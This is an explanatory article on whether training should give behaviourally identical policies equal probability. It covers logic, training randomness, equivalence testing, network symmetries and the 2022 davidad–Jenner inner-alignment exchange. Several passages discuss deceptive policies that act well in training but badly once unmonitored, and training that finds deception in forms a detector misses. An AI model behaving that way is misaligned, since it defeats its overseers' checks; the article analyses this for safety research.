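# Extensional equivalence of policies: should identical behaviour receive identical probability in training?

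## Policies, implementations and the origin of the question

Two policies are extensionally equivalent when they give the same response to every possible input, even if they work differently inside. The term comes from logic, where the extension of a function is the complete set of its input-output pairs. In machine learning, a training procedure returns one of very many possible networks, and some of those networks may behave identically. The question is whether the procedure gives each of these the same probability of being returned, and whether it should. This question came up in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It arose in the comments under davidad's *Reframing inner alignment* (2022), partly through a misunderstanding.

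### Behaviour and implementation

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a function from histories to distributions over actions. Given everything the agent has done and observed so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. A policy is deterministic if, after every history, it gives one action probability 1. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a simpler setting, in which the current state stands in for the whole history, and calls any mapping from states to action probabilities a policy, whether or not it is optimal.

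A program that sorts lists of whole numbers is a simple policy. The list is the observation and the sorted list is the action. Such a program could use insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. It could also use merge sort, which cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method and then merges the two. Both programs return 3, 5, 8 for the list 8, 3, 5, and they agree on every other list, but their internal steps have little in common. For a thousand numbers in the worst order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort never needs more than about 9,000 for a list of that length.

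The two programs are different implementations of the same behaviour. A policy's behaviour is its complete input-output function, and an implementation is a particular program, or setting of a network's weights, that computes that function. All the implementations of one behaviour form an equivalence class. Writers on reinforcement learning often don't need these distinctions. For example, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* usually treats "agent" and "policy" as the same thing.

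Neural networks can also reach the same result by different routes. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Each transformer had two attention heads, the components that select which earlier items in the input affect the next output. When the numbers were drawn uniformly, the heads divided the range between them, and each copied the numbers in its own part. When the numbers in the lists lay closer together, one head did the copying and the other came to counteract it. Both networks learned to sort, but they are only a loose parallel to the two programs, because transformers output probabilities, and two that were trained separately need not agree on those exactly. An exactly equivalent network is easy to produce by hand,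 by swapping two neurons in a hidden layer together with all their connections.

Many pairs of networks that look the same in training are not extensionally equivalent, because the definition covers every possible input, including inputs that never occur in training. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting fails, 66 networks accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%. A network from the first group is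 not extensionally equivalent to one from the second, although both are almost always right on strings like those in training.

### The distinction in logic

Logicians distinguished behaviour from implementation long before anyone trained a neural network. Church (1941), in *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion*, asked when two functions count as the same and described two answers. "Functions in extension" are the same if they accept the same arguments and give the same value for each. "Functions in intension" can differ because their rules differ in meaning, even if the rules always yield the same result.

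The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) illustrates the difference with two rules: add one to a number, or add two and then subtract one. They give the same set of input-output pairs, and so the same function in that sense, but they are arguably different rules because the second has an extra step. The entry also warns that "intensional" has another use in the philosophy of language, where functions are intensionally equivalent if they agree in every possible world. The two rules are equivalent in that sense too, since arithmetic is the same in every possible world. Philosophers call a distinction fine enough to separate them "hyperintensional". The word "implementation" avoids the ambiguity of "intensional".

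Church declined to say which notion of a difference between rules was the true one. He wrote that there are many, "involving various degrees of intensionality", and research on neural networks has met the same difficulty. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face on which 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found that such networks treat numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles. The 2023 study found that similar networks often use a different method, which works from the midpoint between two points on the circle. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then reported that both kinds of network carry out an approximate version of a single, more abstract procedure, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends on how detailed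 the description is. Extensional equivalence is the coarsest standard of sameness because it considers only inputs and outputs.

### Training as a random draw

Training usually begins from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. Programmers control both with seeds, numbers that fix a random number generator's output. Varying either one is enough to change the result. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect in sets of five language models with 300 million parameters each. The standard deviation of their final loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

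Such small differences in score can go with large differences in behaviour. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but on two sets of multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs on individual answers settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues also found cases where changing only the starting weights, or only the data order, moved accuracy on the unusual strings by more than 90 percentage points.

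Training a network repeatedly with the same random seeds can still produce different weights. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) retrained an image generator 24 times with identical starting weights, data order and training noise. Tiny rounding differences between processors working in parallel still caused the final weights to differ, typically by 5 to 6% of their overall size. The score for image quality hardly changed, although similar scores do not establish that the networks behaved identically.

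A training procedure T therefore defines a probability distribution over implementations. Suppose a procedure for finding sorting programs returns insertion sort with probability 0.6, merge sort with 0.3 and a faulty program with 0.1. Adding the probabilities within each equivalence class gives the distribution over behaviours, with 0.9 for correct sorting and 0.1 for the fault. This T does not treat equivalent implementations alike, because insertion sort is twice as likely as merge sort. A procedure that returned each of these two with probability 0.45 would treat them alike and have the same distribution over behaviours.

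In theory, network weights vary continuously, so a single setting normally has probability zero. If one weight is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the chance that it equals exactly 1.3 is zero, but the chance that it falls between 1.3 and 1.5 is 0.1. The density, which is the probability per unit of length or, with many weights, per unit of volume, can differ from point to point. Here it is one half everywhere. Density also depends on the units. If the same weight is measured on a scale from 0 to 4, the density drops to one quarter, although the probabilities don't change. For continuous weights, "the same probability" for two implementations therefore has to refer to densities or to regions of weights.

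To pass from weights to behaviours one adds up density instead of separate probabilities. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, start from the parameter-function map, here F, which takes each setting of the weights θ to the function that the network then computes. If p(θ) is the density of the weights, the probability of a behaviour b is

P(b) = ∫ I(F(θ) = b) p(θ) dθ,

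where I equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. The integral collects the density of all weights that compute b and ignores the rest. With the density of the random starting weights for p, it gives the chance that an untrained network already computes b. To get the chance for a trained network, Mingard and colleagues also average over where the optimiser ends up from each starting point. The answer then reflects the size of b's "basin of attraction", meaning the set of starting weights from which training arrives at b.

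### The exchange of December 2022

The argument over equivalent policies grew out of an older division of the alignment problem. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) introduced the term "inner alignment" and separated what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that outer alignment is the problem of matching the loss function to human goals, while inner alignment concerns the possibility that the trained model carries out its own search in pursuit of some other objective. Such a model is called a "mesa-optimiser".

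On 11 December 2022 David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a different division on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, and credited the idea to John Wentworth. Its first step, "Reward Specification", is to find a scoring function J such that any policy with a nearly maximal score is desirable. The second, "Adequate Policy Learning", is to find a policy that does score nearly the maximum. In symbols, Reward Specification succeeds if for some margin ε

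|J(π) − max J| < ε implies that π is safe,

and Adequate Policy Learning succeeds if T returns a policy π within that margin with probability greater than p. Together they imply that T returns a safe policy with probability greater than p. Following a remark of Paul Christiano's, davidad presented this as only one kind of strategy for alignment.

Mesa-optimisers still helped explain why the second step of the scheme is hard. Training evaluates a policy on a finite sample of situations, whereas J depends on what the policy does everywhere, even in states that training may never reach. If the policy understands the world well enough to plan, this gap can lead it to pursue something else competently rather than make ordinary mistakes. The usual response is to ensure that the policy contains an optimiser for J, or at least no optimiser for anything else. Davidad thought this was neither necessary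 nor sufficient for safety. An upload of a reliably ethical person would contain many other optimisers and still be safe, and a policy with the right aim could still kill everyone through incompetence. Davidad agreed on this point with Alex Turner (*Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*), but did not share Turner's low opinion of plans that begin with a scoring function.

The trouble began when the post then said that an inner-alignment solution was "certainly not robust" if it was "not invariant to extensional equivalence of policies". A function is invariant in this sense if it gives the same result for all members of an equivalence class. It was less clear what invariance should mean for a "solution", which might be a training procedure, a test within one, or something else.

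The alignment researcher Erik Jenner raised two main questions in a comment. One was whether J takes as input a complete description of the policy, including its conduct in very rare cases, so that Reward Specification would have to deal with deceptive policies, which behave well in training for strategic reasons and would behave badly elsewhere. Davidad answered that it does, because J evaluates a policy on all trajectories, and a deceptive policy that is bad must do something bad on some of them. The first step only has to define J. The second includes computing guaranteed bounds on it, which davidad expected to be extremely hard. Turner objected that some policies would probably exploit weaknesses in J and do harm while still scoring well. Davidad agreed that this held for most choices of J and classed it as a failure of outer alignment. Since J depends only on what a policy does, extensionally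 equivalent policies always receive the same score.

Jenner also asked whether the sentence on invariance meant that the training procedure should sample any two extensionally equal policies with the same probability, or the same density. Jenner wrote that this would be "an extremely strong and unnecessary condition", since a single good policy is enough.

In reply, davidad said he had "meant something very different". T did not have to respect extensional equivalence. Because T outputs policies rather than taking them as inputs, one can always "quotient" its result, that is, treat equivalent policies as one and add up their probabilities, as with the 0.6 and the 0.3 for the sorting programs. The sentence was about detectors, procedures that inspect the inside of a policy for signs of misalignment and steer the search for policies accordingly. davidad worried that the search could find the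 same deceptive behaviour in a form the detector misses. The edited sentence applies the condition to an "inner-misalignment-detector" instead of the solution as a whole. Jenner replied that this made much more sense, but doubted that a useful detector has to be perfect.

The exchange left open whether a training procedure should give extensionally equivalent policies the same probability and, separately, whether a detector should classify them the same way. A procedure could return insertion sort twice as often as merge sort and still use a detector that passes both. But if the detector rejects only merge sort, and training discards whatever the detector rejects, the two sorts will also have unequal probabilities of being returned.

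## What counts as identical behaviour, and whether it can be checked

Whether a training procedure treats equivalent policies alike depends on which policies count as equivalent. Two policies are extensionally equivalent if they assign the same action probabilities after every possible history. Research on learning and games often uses weaker relations, which require only that policies earn the same reward, bring about the same events, or give the same answers on the training data.

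### From equal reward to equal behaviour

In each round of a game, the player either continues, which pays 1 and leads to another round, or stops, which pays 2 and ends the game. Each round of delay halves the value of a payment. Stopping at once is worth 2. Continuing once and then stopping is worth 1 + ½ × 2, which is also 2, and continuing forever is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which is 2 as well. Every policy in this game has an expected reward of 2, so they are all equivalent under a relation that compares only expected reward.

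A stricter relation compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure gives the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted in the same way as later payments. Expected reward depends only on this measure, so two policies that share it have the same expected reward under any scheme of payments, though they can still act differently. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that under mild conditions every policy has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state. In the game above, the policy that matches "continue once, then stop" continues with probability 2/3 in every round. Both have a discounted count of 1 for continuing and ½ for stopping. But "continue once, then stop" always plays two rounds, while the other policy stops immediately in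 a third of its games and continues at least ten times in about 2% of them.

Two policies can also produce exactly the same games without being extensionally equivalent. Suppose two policies both continue once and then stop. If two "continue" moves had already happened, one would stop and the other would continue forever, but neither policy's own play ever reaches that point.

| Policy | Expected reward | Discounted count of "continue" | "Continue" moves in its games | Its move after two "continue" moves |
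|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2 | 0 | Always none | Stop |
| Continue with probability 2/3 in every round | 2 | 1 | Any number | Continue with probability 2/3 |
| Continue once, then stop | 2 | 1 | Always one | Stop |
| Continue once, then stop, but never stop after two | 2 | 1 | Always one | Continue |

Histories that a policy never reaches by itself matter because something else may put the policy in one of them. Another player might make the first two moves and then hand over the game. A user can give a language model a conversation containing replies that the model never wrote.

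### Equivalent strategies in game theory

Game theorists often ignore such unreached histories on purpose. Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, describe a player who first chooses between x, which ends the game, and y, which leads to a further choice between a and b. The strategies "x, then a" and "x, then b" are formally different, but a player who follows either never gets to choose between a and b. Two strategies are realization-equivalent if they lead to the same path through the game whatever the other players and chance do. Harold Kuhn proved that two strategies are equivalent in this sense exactly when they leave the same decision points reachable and prescribe the same behaviour at those points.

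Battigalli and colleagues use "behavioral equivalence" for strategies that produce the same path against every possible opponent. This is weaker than having the same behaviour in the extensional sense, but stronger than matching in a single environment. It is also stronger than payoff equivalence, since different paths may end in the same payoffs.

Kuhn's better-known theorem concerns two ways of randomising. In game theory, a policy that gives action probabilities after each history is called a behaviour strategy, while a mixed strategy draws one complete plan at the start and follows it. Foo and Schipper (2025) state in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they knew and did earlier. Suppose a player draws either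 "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability. A player who randomises at each turn can reproduce this by choosing the first direction at random and then repeating it, but only if they remember the first turn. A policy that randomises step by step can therefore produce the same distribution of events as one that draws a plan at the start, provided it has access to the whole history.

### Agreement on the training inputs

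Where agreement on the training inputs falls in this order depends on what those inputs are. If they include every history that either policy can reach in an environment, two policies that agree on them produce the same trajectories there. If they are only a sample, the policies may not even earn the same reward. Agreement on the training inputs is weaker than extensional equivalence unless training covers every possible input.

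In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), Gross, Betten and Spieker compared policies exactly within one environment. They trained 100 neural networks, each with a different random seed, to imitate an optimal policy for a simulated taxi that had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. For each network, they then computed every state the taxi could reach and the probability of every transition. The networks fell into ten classes with identical behaviour in this environment. The largest class contained 82 networks, all of which completed the five jobs with probability 1.

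The networks in this class gave different weights to features such as fuel and position. Gross and colleagues tested five of them on longer tasks. With seven jobs, one still succeeded every time, one succeeded in 94% of cases, one in 18%, and two never did. The networks were therefore not extensionally equivalent, although no observation of the taxi completing five jobs could have distinguished them.

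Suppose a deceptive policy matches a good one throughout training but acts badly once it finds that nobody is monitoring it. The two then give different action probabilities after at least one history, so they are not extensionally equivalent, even though they agree on the training inputs. A rule that equivalent policies must have equal probability therefore does not restrict how training divides probability between them. The rule would apply only if the deceptive policy gave the same action probabilities as the good one after every possible history, and it would then behave just as well, however it reasoned internally.

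"Any possible history" must include histories in the real world. In the 2022 exchange, Jenner pointed out that a scoring function evaluates policies inside some model of the environment, and that a policy might detect where the model differs from reality. It could then behave well on every trajectory in the model and badly after deployment. davidad accepted this as a weakness but expected the added risk to grow only in proportion to the gap between the model and reality, so if no event's probability differed by more than 1% between the two, the chance of failure from this source should be about 1% at most.

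### Approximate agreement

Trained networks rarely match exactly, so researchers often use looser standards. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) discusses two. Networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs always differ by less than a margin ε. They are Top-1 equivalent if they always give the highest score to the same answer.

Neither standard implies the other. A network that gives two actions probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 has the same top action as one that gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The two networks act identically if they always take the top action, but very differently if they choose actions at random according to these probabilities. Conversely, probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 are close to 0.499 and 0.501, but the top action is different.

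Small differences can also build up. If two policies have a 1% chance of choosing differently at each step, the chance that they choose alike for 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Approximate agreement also does not divide policies into separate classes. One policy can be within ε of a second, and the second within ε of a third, while the first and third are almost 2ε apart. Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, compares policies by their responses to a chosen set of probes and calls all policies within ε of a given one an "equivalence class". Such sets overlap, so summing probability within each would count some policies more than once, a problem that exact equivalence avoids.

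Whether a test can tell two policies apart also depends on the choice of probes. In Galozy's experiments, an agent on a grid could find out which of two places held the reward, or skip this step and always go to the more likely one. The agent that skipped it earned a high reward when the usual place was right 90% of the time, but did much worse when that fell to 10%. Showing both agents where the reward is and recording where they go distinguishes them without waiting for conditions to change.

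### Running time and energy

Insertion sort and merge sort are extensionally equivalent if their output is just the sorted list, but not if it also includes the time at which the list arrives. The appropriate description depends on what the environment responds to. Laroche and colleagues treat a policy as a black box whose inner workings are irrelevant unless they "manifest in the environment". A delay affects the environment whenever the world keeps moving while the policy computes, as when a program controls a car's brakes. Energy use matters if the policy runs on a battery that it may drain.

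The description of an action or of the next observation can include effects such as running time and energy use. The definition of extensional equivalence stays the same, but fewer implementations count as equivalent. Two sorting methods would usually no longer be equivalent, whereas swapping two neurons in a layer would normally still give an equivalent network, because it performs the same number of operations. If the description leaves out time and energy, they are part of the implementation.

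Some computer scientists, including Doubrovinski (2026) in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, find extensional equivalence too coarse for this reason. Requiring identical program text would be too strict, since adding a comment would then create a new algorithm. Yanofsky (2018), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, places algorithms between programs and functions, so Ann's and Bob's versions of merge sort are different programs for the same algorithm. Like Church, Yanofsky does not settle on one standard of sameness, and studies many possible ones together. Extensional equivalence at least has a single definition, though checking it is harder than defining it.

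### Why no general test exists for programs

Rice's theorem rules out a general test for identical behaviour. It covers properties that depend only on the function a program computes, not on its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Computes the same function as merge sort" is one such property.

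The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program M eventually stops on a given input w. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm answers this in every case. Suppose there were a test for some property, and suppose that a program which never returns anything lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite one.) Choose a program Q that has the property, and build a new program that does the following with any input x:

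1. It runs M on w and ignores the result.
2. If M stops, it runs Q on x and returns the answer.

If M stops on w, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. Otherwise, it never returns anything and lacks the property. The supposed test would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Equivalence still can't be checked in general if we consider only programs that always answer, as a usable policy must. Let a program take a number x, run M on w for x steps, and output 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always answers. If M never stops, and only then, it is equivalent to a program that always outputs 0.

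If two programs always produce an output, we can at least confirm a difference between them by trying one input after another until their outputs disagree. This can fail for programs in general, because one may still be running and we may not know whether it will finish. Doubrovinski notes that the general equivalence problem is "Π₂-complete", which makes it harder than the halting problem. Even with a device that solved the halting problem, we could confirm any difference between two programs but not always their equivalence.

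These results concern a method that has to work for all programs. It is still possible to prove that some particular pairs of programs are equivalent, and the proof for insertion sort and merge sort is a textbook exercise.

### Finite circuits and neural networks

A network of fixed size, running on a digital computer and reading inputs of limited length, has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one can decide whether two such networks are equivalent by trying every input. The same is true of logic circuits, but a circuit with n input bits has 2ⁿ possible inputs. For 300 bits, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

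Cleverer methods exist, but deciding whether two circuits are equivalent is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here, the proof is a single input on which the circuits disagree. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. Equivalence is this hard because we can build a circuit that computes any given logical formula. That circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when no assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, and deciding whether a formula has this property is the standard coNP-complete problem. A method that settled every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the circuits' size) would prove P = NP, which remains an open question.

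Much of the theory of neural networks concerns ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A network's inputs can be any real numbers, so nobody can check whether two networks are equivalent by trying every input. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that checking equivalence is nevertheless easy for networks with one hidden layer, but coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers above one.

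Their method subtracts one network from the other and checks whether the result is zero everywhere. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron bends the function along a single flat boundary. The algorithm groups the neurons that share a boundary and checks whether their bends cancel. If they all cancel, the difference has no bends, and a few test points show whether it is zero. For networks with two hidden layers, Stargalla and colleagues turn any logical formula into a network that outputs zero everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula, and otherwise outputs a positive number near each satisfying assignment. Checking whether this network matches one that always outputs zero is therefore as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

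Allowing small differences does not make the worst case easier. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. Practical cases can be much easier, especially when one network is a slightly altered copy of the other. Teuber and colleagues built a tool that tracks the difference between two networks layer by layer. On trimmed networks for classifying particle jets at CERN, its median speed was more than 300 times that of a leading general-purpose verifier. The approach did not help with plain Top-1 equivalence.

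### When two networks compute the same function

Another approach is to find all the changes to a network that preserve its function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines functional equivalence relative to a domain of inputs, so two networks can be equivalent on one domain but not on a larger one. For example, a ReLU neuron that receives x returns x for every input between 0 and 1, just as the identity function does, but it returns 0 when x is −1.

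For networks that use the smooth function tanh in place of ReLU, only two kinds of change to the parameters leave the network's function unchanged, apart from degenerate cases such as duplicate neurons. One can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, or reverse the signs of a neuron's constant and of all the weights going into and out of it, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) recounts this result, which Vlačić and Bölcskei showed earlier. A single hidden layer of ten neurons allows 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings.

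ReLU networks allow reordering too, and they also allow rescaling. Doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving the weights that come out of it changes nothing. Since any positive factor works, each setting belongs to a continuous family of equivalent ones. Other equivalences involve several layers. Writing ρ(x) for the larger of x and 0,

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

for every x, although the left side describes a network with two hidden layers and the right side a network with one.

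Zhang and Bölcskei found a complete set of rules for such changes. They translate each network into a formula of Łukasiewicz logic, in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1, and extend the logic's axioms to handle weights that are not whole numbers. Two non-degenerate ReLU networks compute the same function for inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if these axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's in finitely many steps. The result does not provide a quick way to find those steps, and the hardness result of Stargalla and colleagues makes it unlikely that a quick way exists for every pair of networks.

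*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) showed that ReLU networks with equivalents beyond reordering and rescaling fill a positive volume of weight space, so they are not rare exceptions. When a network has no such further equivalents, one can often recover its weights from its outputs, up to reordering and rescaling. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) established that these networks also fill a positive volume. The size and shape of an equivalence class can therefore differ between behaviours, even within one architecture.

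### What it takes to "quotient" a training procedure

These results put limits on davidad's remark that one can always "quotient" the output of a training procedure T by extensional equivalence. The remark is correct about adding up probabilities, since each program belongs to exactly one equivalence class. It is also easy to sample from the distribution over behaviours by running T and using whatever program it returns, without having to know which other programs behave identically.

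Computing the probability of a behaviour can be impossible. Suppose T returns one of two programs, each with probability ½. One always outputs 0, and the other is the program described earlier that outputs 1 once M has stopped. The behaviour of always outputting 0 then has probability 1 if M never stops, because both programs share it, and probability ½ if M stops. An algorithm that could compute this probability for every M would solve the halting problem.

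A more ambitious way to take the quotient would be to replace every program with a standard representative of its class, so that equivalent programs become the same text. Such representatives exist mathematically, since one could choose the first program in alphabetical order that has the given behaviour. But no algorithm can find them in general. An algorithm that did could also decide whether two programs are equivalent, by converting both and comparing the results.

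Richard Friedberg proved in 1958, however, that an algorithm can generate an endless list of programs in which every computable function appears exactly once, including functions that give no answer for some inputs. A training procedure that chose only from this list would automatically treat equivalent policies alike, because no two programs on the list are equivalent. But no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and find its equivalent on the list. Nor can an algorithm generate such a list for only the functions that always give an answer. If one could, we could define a new function whose value at n is one more than the nth function's value at n. This function would be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from every function on the list.

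For some neural networks, a standard form is easy to compute. In a non-degenerate tanh network, one can work through the hidden layers from the input onwards, reversing signs so that each neuron's first non-zero incoming weight is positive, and then sort the neurons by their incoming weights. Two such networks compute the same function exactly when this procedure gives them the same weights. For ReLU networks, one would rescale each neuron's incoming weights to a fixed total size instead of reversing signs. This works if reordering and rescaling are the only ways to produce an equivalent network. If there are other ways, two equivalent networks can still end up with different weights.

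## Several meanings of equal probability

Jenner's question of whether a training procedure should give extensionally equal policies the same probability could have meant at least three things. Let w be a setting of the weights, p(w) the probability or density with which the procedure returns w, and F(w) the behaviour that w computes.

- Requirement A: all implementations of a behaviour have equal probability, or equal density if the weights are continuous. In other words, p(w) depends on w only through F(w).
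- Requirement B: a behaviour's total probability does not depend on how many implementations it has.
- Requirement C: training that starts from two equivalent implementations leads to the same distribution over behaviours.

A is the closest to Jenner's wording. A procedure can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

### A network with two weights

Suppose a network receives one bit, x, and has two weights, a and b, each 0 or 1. Its output is a AND b AND x, so it copies x if a and b are both 1 and always outputs 0 otherwise. "Copy x" therefore has one implementation, (1,1), and "always 0" has three: (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0).

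A uniform draw returns each setting with probability 1/4, so it meets A. It gives "copy x" a probability of 1/4 and "always 0" a probability of 3/4. It fails B because the probability of "copy x" changes if we add a third weight, so that the output is a AND b AND c AND x. The network can still compute only the same two behaviours, but only one of its eight settings copies x, so the probability falls to 1/8.

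A procedure can meet B by fixing the probability of each behaviour first. Suppose it gives each behaviour 1/2 and divides the 1/2 for "always 0" equally among its three implementations. Then (1,1) has probability 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6, which satisfies both A and B. If a third weight were added, "always 0" would have seven implementations with probability 1/14 each, and each behaviour would still have probability 1/2. B does not require the behaviours to be equally likely. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would also satisfy it, provided they stayed the same when the number of implementations changed.

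Suppose a procedure draws the weights uniformly, but replaces any network that always outputs 0 with (0,0). It returns (1,1) with probability 1/4 and (0,0) with probability 3/4. This violates A, because (0,1) is equivalent to (0,0) but never appears. Yet the distribution over behaviours is the same as for the uniform draw.

| Procedure | (1,1) | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | "Copy x" | "Always 0" | Meets A | Meets B |
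|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes | No |
| Half for each behaviour, shared equally | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes |
| Uniform draw, then (0,0) for every "always 0" | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | No | No |
| Half for each behaviour, (0,0) for "always 0" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | No | Yes |

Replacing every "always 0" network with (0,0) is one way to take the "quotient" that davidad mentioned. It removes any differences between equivalent implementations but leaves the totals at 1/4 and 3/4, which still reflect the number of implementations. Taking the quotient therefore makes A unnecessary but does not achieve B.

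### The same problem in biology

Biologists who model gene regulation have encountered the difference between A and B. In their models, each gene is on or off, and a Boolean function of other genes determines its next state. Many of these functions are "nested canalizing", meaning that a list of rules can compute them: if gene 1 is on, output 0; otherwise, if gene 2 is off, output 0; and so on. Swapping neighbouring rules that have the same output doesn't change the function, so some functions have many more lists than others.

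The usual way to generate such functions is to draw the order of the rules, their conditions and their outputs uniformly. Ghosh and Kadelka (2026) point out in *Uniform sampling of canalizing Boolean functions reveals hidden biases in Boolean network analysis* that this makes every list of rules equally likely, but not every function. With four inputs, the functions fall into four groups according to which rules can change places. The usual method gives each group a probability of 1/4, whereas drawing functions uniformly would give the groups probabilities of 1/23, 4/23, 6/23 and 12/23. A function in the smallest group can be written as 48 different lists and one in the largest as only 4, so the usual method makes the first function 12 times as likely as the second.

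The choice affects the functions' average sensitivity, which is the expected number of inputs that would change the output if flipped one at a time. Under the usual method it averages exactly 1, however many inputs there are, but with equally likely functions it rises towards about 1.183 as the number of inputs grows. Ghosh and Kadelka compared both baselines with 122 published models of gene networks and found a stronger bias towards low-sensitivity functions than the usual baseline had suggested.

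Their corrected sampler meets B but not A. It makes all functions equally likely partly by never producing some of the lists that could represent them. They do not consider the usual method wrong in itself, since it may be appropriate if the lists reflect the biological process being studied.

### Why A alone does not change behaviour

Requirement A does not constrain the distribution over behaviours. Suppose a procedure returns behaviour b with probability P(b), and b has N(b) implementations. We could run this procedure, note the resulting behaviour b, and return one of its N(b) implementations uniformly at random. Each implementation would have probability P(b)/N(b), so the new procedure would meet A, but every behaviour would have the same probability as before.

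Finding all the implementations of a behaviour may be infeasible in practice, but the argument holds as long as such a procedure exists mathematically. So whether a procedure meets A can matter only if something later reads or reuses the policy's internals.

Without a detector, two training procedures have the same distribution over behaviours: one draws uniformly, and the other uses (0,0) for every "always 0". Suppose a detector rejects (0,0), and training draws again after each rejection. The first procedure then ends with "copy x" with probability 1/3 and "always 0" with probability 2/3, while the second always ends with "copy x".

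### Training further from equivalent networks

Requirement C applies to further training because further training reuses the network's internals. Suppose training shows the AND network the input 1, for which the correct output is 1. If the network is wrong, the training rule tries changing each weight by itself and keeps a change that gives the correct output. From (0,1), it reaches (1,1), and the network now copies x. From (0,0), neither change helps, so the network still always outputs 0. C fails because the two networks behaved identically before this training but behave differently after it.

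When C fails, A can affect behaviour. This rule turns (0,1) and (1,0) into (1,1), so after a uniform draw "copy x" ends with probability 3/4. If the first procedure instead uses (0,0) for every "always 0", the probability of "copy x" remains 1/4. If further training met C, the choice between equivalent starting points would not affect the outcome.

Meeting A does not guarantee C. Suppose a training rule swaps (0,0) and (1,1) and leaves the other two settings unchanged. If the starting weights are uniform, the final weights are uniform too, so the procedure as a whole meets A. But (0,0) and (0,1) are equivalent starting points that lead to different behaviours.

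Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, also fails C. It changes each weight in proportion to that weight's effect on the error. Let a and b now be any real numbers, and let the output be a × b × x. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both output x. Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 2, the error is half the squared difference, and the step size is 0.1. One step takes (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1), which outputs 1.21x, and takes (10, 0.1) to (10.01, 1.1), which outputs about 11x.

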